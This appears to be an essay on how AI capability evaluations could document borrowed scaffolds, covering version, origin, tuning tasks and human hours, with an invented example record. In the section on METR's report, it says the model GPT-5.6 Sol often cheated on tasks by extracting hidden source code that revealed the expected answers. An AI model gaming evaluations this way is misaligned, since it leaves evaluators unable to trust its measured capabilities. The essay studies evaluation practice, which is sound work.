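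The declaration does not mention hours, and arguably it doesn't need to, because it concerns the quality of the elicitation, whoever did the work. A team with an excellent borrowed scaffold could sign it after a day. But a team that has barely looked for easy improvements could also honestly say it knows of none. METR suggested having another team try to beat the score later. That check takes less work if the first team has named its scaffold and version, because the second team can start from the same scaffold.

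AISI's July 2025 protocol requires researchers to report negative results, including the failed attempts that most accounts of a scaffold leave out. AISI shares these reports internally and hopes for wider exchange. An outside team that borrows an AISI scaffold gets the code, but not necessarily the list of ideas AISI tried and dropped.

### What current guidance covers

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its checklist has three questions about elicitation, which cover the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test (with any changes to elicitation), and the elicitation techniques. An evaluator could answer the last question with one line or with a scaffold's full history, depending on what counts as "sufficient detail". Another question covers results under alternative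 conditions, and a run in a bare loop would answer it.

McCaslin and colleagues also complain that companies change published benchmarks without clearly explaining how. Their example is ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test from FutureHouse that OpenAI converted to open-ended questions. OpenAI had a good reason to adapt the borrowed test, since it wanted a harder and more realistic one. But readers can't compare the new scores with older ones unless they know about the change.

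The US standards agency published a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as a voluntary guide to choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from researchers at Princeton, discusses the draft's practices for documenting settings, tracking results and sharing evaluation details. The researchers strongly support its suggestion that evaluators release transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did. Before adopting a scaffold, later borrowers could also use transcripts to see where it had failed.

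The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* builds on the NIST draft. The Network's members are nine countries and the European Union, and its guide is for outside evaluators who reuse existing tests. It recommends that they label versions, record the exact state of the code, and document each change they try, including the ones they discard. Readers would then learn a good deal about the evaluators' own failed attempts, but not about those of whoever built the borrowed parts. The guide mentions "human labour" only as a practical factor in choosing a benchmark. It also leaves agent tests, including the design of scaffolds, to other documents, although scaffolds can contain more inherited work than any other layer.

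The Network advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one part of a benchmark, typically 70–80% of the items, and to report results only on the rest. This prevents a team from tuning to its own test questions. It does not help if the builders of a borrowed scaffold had already tuned it on the whole benchmark, and evaluators can't tell from their own records whether that happened.

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI gives more attention to scaffolds. It asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to use Codex as a "common floor" by running at least a baseline in it. This guards against testing in a stripped-down interface that no serious user would choose. It does not guarantee strong elicitation, since METR had measured a longer time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in its own scaffold than in Codex. OpenAI says that a custom scaffold for each task and model would be ideal but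 is impractical.

The most thorough list of scaffold settings is the "Harness Card" from Zhang and colleagues, who argue that nobody should compare agents without disclosing their scaffolds. Its seven groups of fields cover topics including tools, memory, retries and permissions. The table quotes the entries most relevant to borrowed parts.

| Source | Wording | What it would reveal about a borrowed scaffold |
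|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues | "describe the elicitation techniques for the test in sufficient detail" | Depends on how much detail the evaluator gives |
| International Network | "model version, provider, code commit hash, and all relevant protocol settings" | Which code the evaluators ran |
| International Network | "which settings were tried, which were discarded" | The evaluators' own failed attempts |
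| OpenAI | "the model, reasoning setting, tool access, harness, and safeguards" | Which scaffold they used |
| OpenAI | "turns, tokens, attempts/retries, wall-clock time, inference cost" | What the runs consumed |
| Zhang and colleagues | "Agent loop, stopping rule, retry policy, escalation behavior" | How the scaffold works |

OpenAI comes closest to asking about labour when, in a separate table, it asks evaluators to report the "budget/effort allowed". An evaluator could reasonably include staff time under "effort", but OpenAI doesn't define the word, and its detailed list of budget items covers only the runs. The list also has no entry for a scaffold's builder or version. The Harness Card has no entry for a scaffold's origin, the hours spent building it, or the models and tasks its builders used to tune it.

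Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that the settings on their card matter. They ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The plainest scaffold kept the whole record of a run and did not retry when a tool failed. The fullest summarised old steps, retried failed tools, checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. GLM-5.1 scored 52.5% in the plainest and 65.5% in the fullest, and GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 each gained 8.5 points. A reader with the card could see all of those differences, but not how long the extra features took to build.

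The researchers acknowledge that public scaffolds come from teams with "different engineering budgets", which is one reason public scores can't show which features help. An entry for hours would at least show how much those budgets differed.

### Two reports from 2026

Even a careful evaluator may publish little about a scaffold's history. METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, a month after OpenAI published its playbook. The table compares that summary with the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who had good reason to describe their scaffolds fully.

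| | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Zhang and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | ReAct | Three, labelled minimal, improved and full |
| Version | Not given | No version number, but 25 settings and design choices |
| Origin | "Our ReAct agent harness", with no earlier source | Not given, apart from SWE-bench's software for running and scoring tasks |
| Adaptation work | Not given | No changes to model settings to suit a scaffold; otherwise not given |
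| People's hours | Not given | Not given |
| Cost of the runs | Not given | $215.79 and 84.4 hours of running time |

Neither report gives a figure for people's hours, whether new or inherited. Zhang and colleagues' 84.4 hours are machine time, added up as if the runs had happened one after another. The total covers only the final runs they selected, not any earlier ones. Two reports are too few to show what evaluators generally publish, but METR is among the more open evaluators, and Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper to argue for disclosure.

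In METR's case, the missing version could matter more than the missing hours. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement, and believes that a scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Someone who reran the test with a slightly different ReAct prompt might therefore get a very different result without knowing why.

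METR also mentions that OpenAI gave it a "Codex harness setup guide for third-party assessors". The guide is inherited effort because it contains what OpenAI's staff have learned about running the model. METR does not state in the summary whether it ran a baseline in Codex or used any of the guide's advice in its own scaffold, though one sentence would have been enough.

Leaving out a part's origin can also confuse people who follow the field closely. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticises METR for testing every model in its "proprietary harness called 'Inspect'". The critic mistook AISI's evaluation framework for a scaffold that METR had built.

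### An illustrative record

A more complete record would describe a single evaluation, because one model may go through many. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for alignment tests by AISI and by Apollo Research, and each team may have borrowed different parts. The record also has to identify exactly what the team tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms with different safeguards, so a refusal by one form is weak evidence of how the other would respond.

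The following record is an invented example. A team has tested a new model on 60 private web-research tasks, using three borrowed components.

| | Scaffold | Browsing tool | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2.3.1, with the commit identifier | 0.9 | Undated; the team saved a copy |
| Origin | University group, extending an older open-source agent | The evaluators' own institute, last year | The model's developer |
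| Public or private | Public | Private | Private, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Models and tasks used for tuning | Two 2025 models; all of a public software-repair benchmark | One 2025 model; 30 practice searches | Unknown |
| Inherited hours | 300–700, including the older agent once | 60 | Unknown |
| Method | Commit history: working sessions for the low figure, active months at one day a week for the high one | Timesheets | The developer gave no figure |
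| Adaptation hours | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| Known defects | Cuts off long tool outputs | Fails on pages that need a login | Tells the model to ask the user questions, though no user is present |

The team spent 40 hours, 18 on adaptation and 22 on reading failed runs and improving the instructions. A reader can work out the fresh and cumulative counts from this record, and could work out the other two if the team added how many evaluations share each part and how many hours it would take to rebuild. The record also shows possible problems that a total would not. For example, the builders tuned the scaffold for repairing software, but the team used it for web research. Reporting a bare loop's score alongside the record would show whether that mattered.

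### Is the record worth keeping?

Most of this record would add little work for evaluators, who already have plenty to write down. McCaslin and colleagues point out that companies prepare model reports on tight commercial schedules, and the Network leaves open which practices a team with few resources should put first. A team that follows the Network's advice has already saved the version, and it can log its adaptation hours as it goes. Estimating the inherited hours takes longest, and the builders are in a much better position to do it. If ten teams each spent two hours studying the same commit history, they would use 20 hours in total and produce worse estimates than the builders could make in one hour.

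A team with time for only a few entries should probably record the version, the tasks used for tuning, and the known defects. These can change how a reader interprets the score, whereas hours mainly affect how much to trust the elicitation. A version number also stays useful after publication. When researchers found real test tasks in one of τ-bench's official scaffolds, anyone who had recorded using that scaffold could tell that their results were affected.

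Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. A company may not want competitors to learn how its scaffold works, and a government may not want to publish a scaffold that is good at hacking. OpenAI makes its whole list subject to security and confidentiality concerns. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of public reports, show them to an independent third party such as AISI, and include that party's statement in the report.

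METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much an evaluator can disclose under such limits. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it contained details "that could accelerate other AI developers". But METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Evaluators could treat a secret scaffold in the same way, by listing it as private, giving a range of hours, which would reveal very little about the design, and marking the rest as withheld.

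Outside evaluators can report only what they are free to publish. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR reports that the review led to no changes it considered problematic, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

The remaining objection is that the numbers would seem more precise than they are. An entry of "500 hours" looks like a measurement even if someone guessed it, and readers may rank a scaffold at 480 hours against one at 520 when either estimate could be wrong by half. Regulators could make this worse by setting a minimum number of hours, which would give teams a reason to borrow the scaffold with the longest history, whether or not it suited the task.

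Ranges avoid most of this problem, and even a wide one can be informative. In the illustrative record, the scaffold and the browsing tool account for 360 to 760 inherited hours, so the team's 40 fresh hours raised the total by between 5% and 11%, or by less if the developer put much work into the prompt. If the score hardly moved during those 40 hours, this range gives readers reason not to treat the result as the model's limit.
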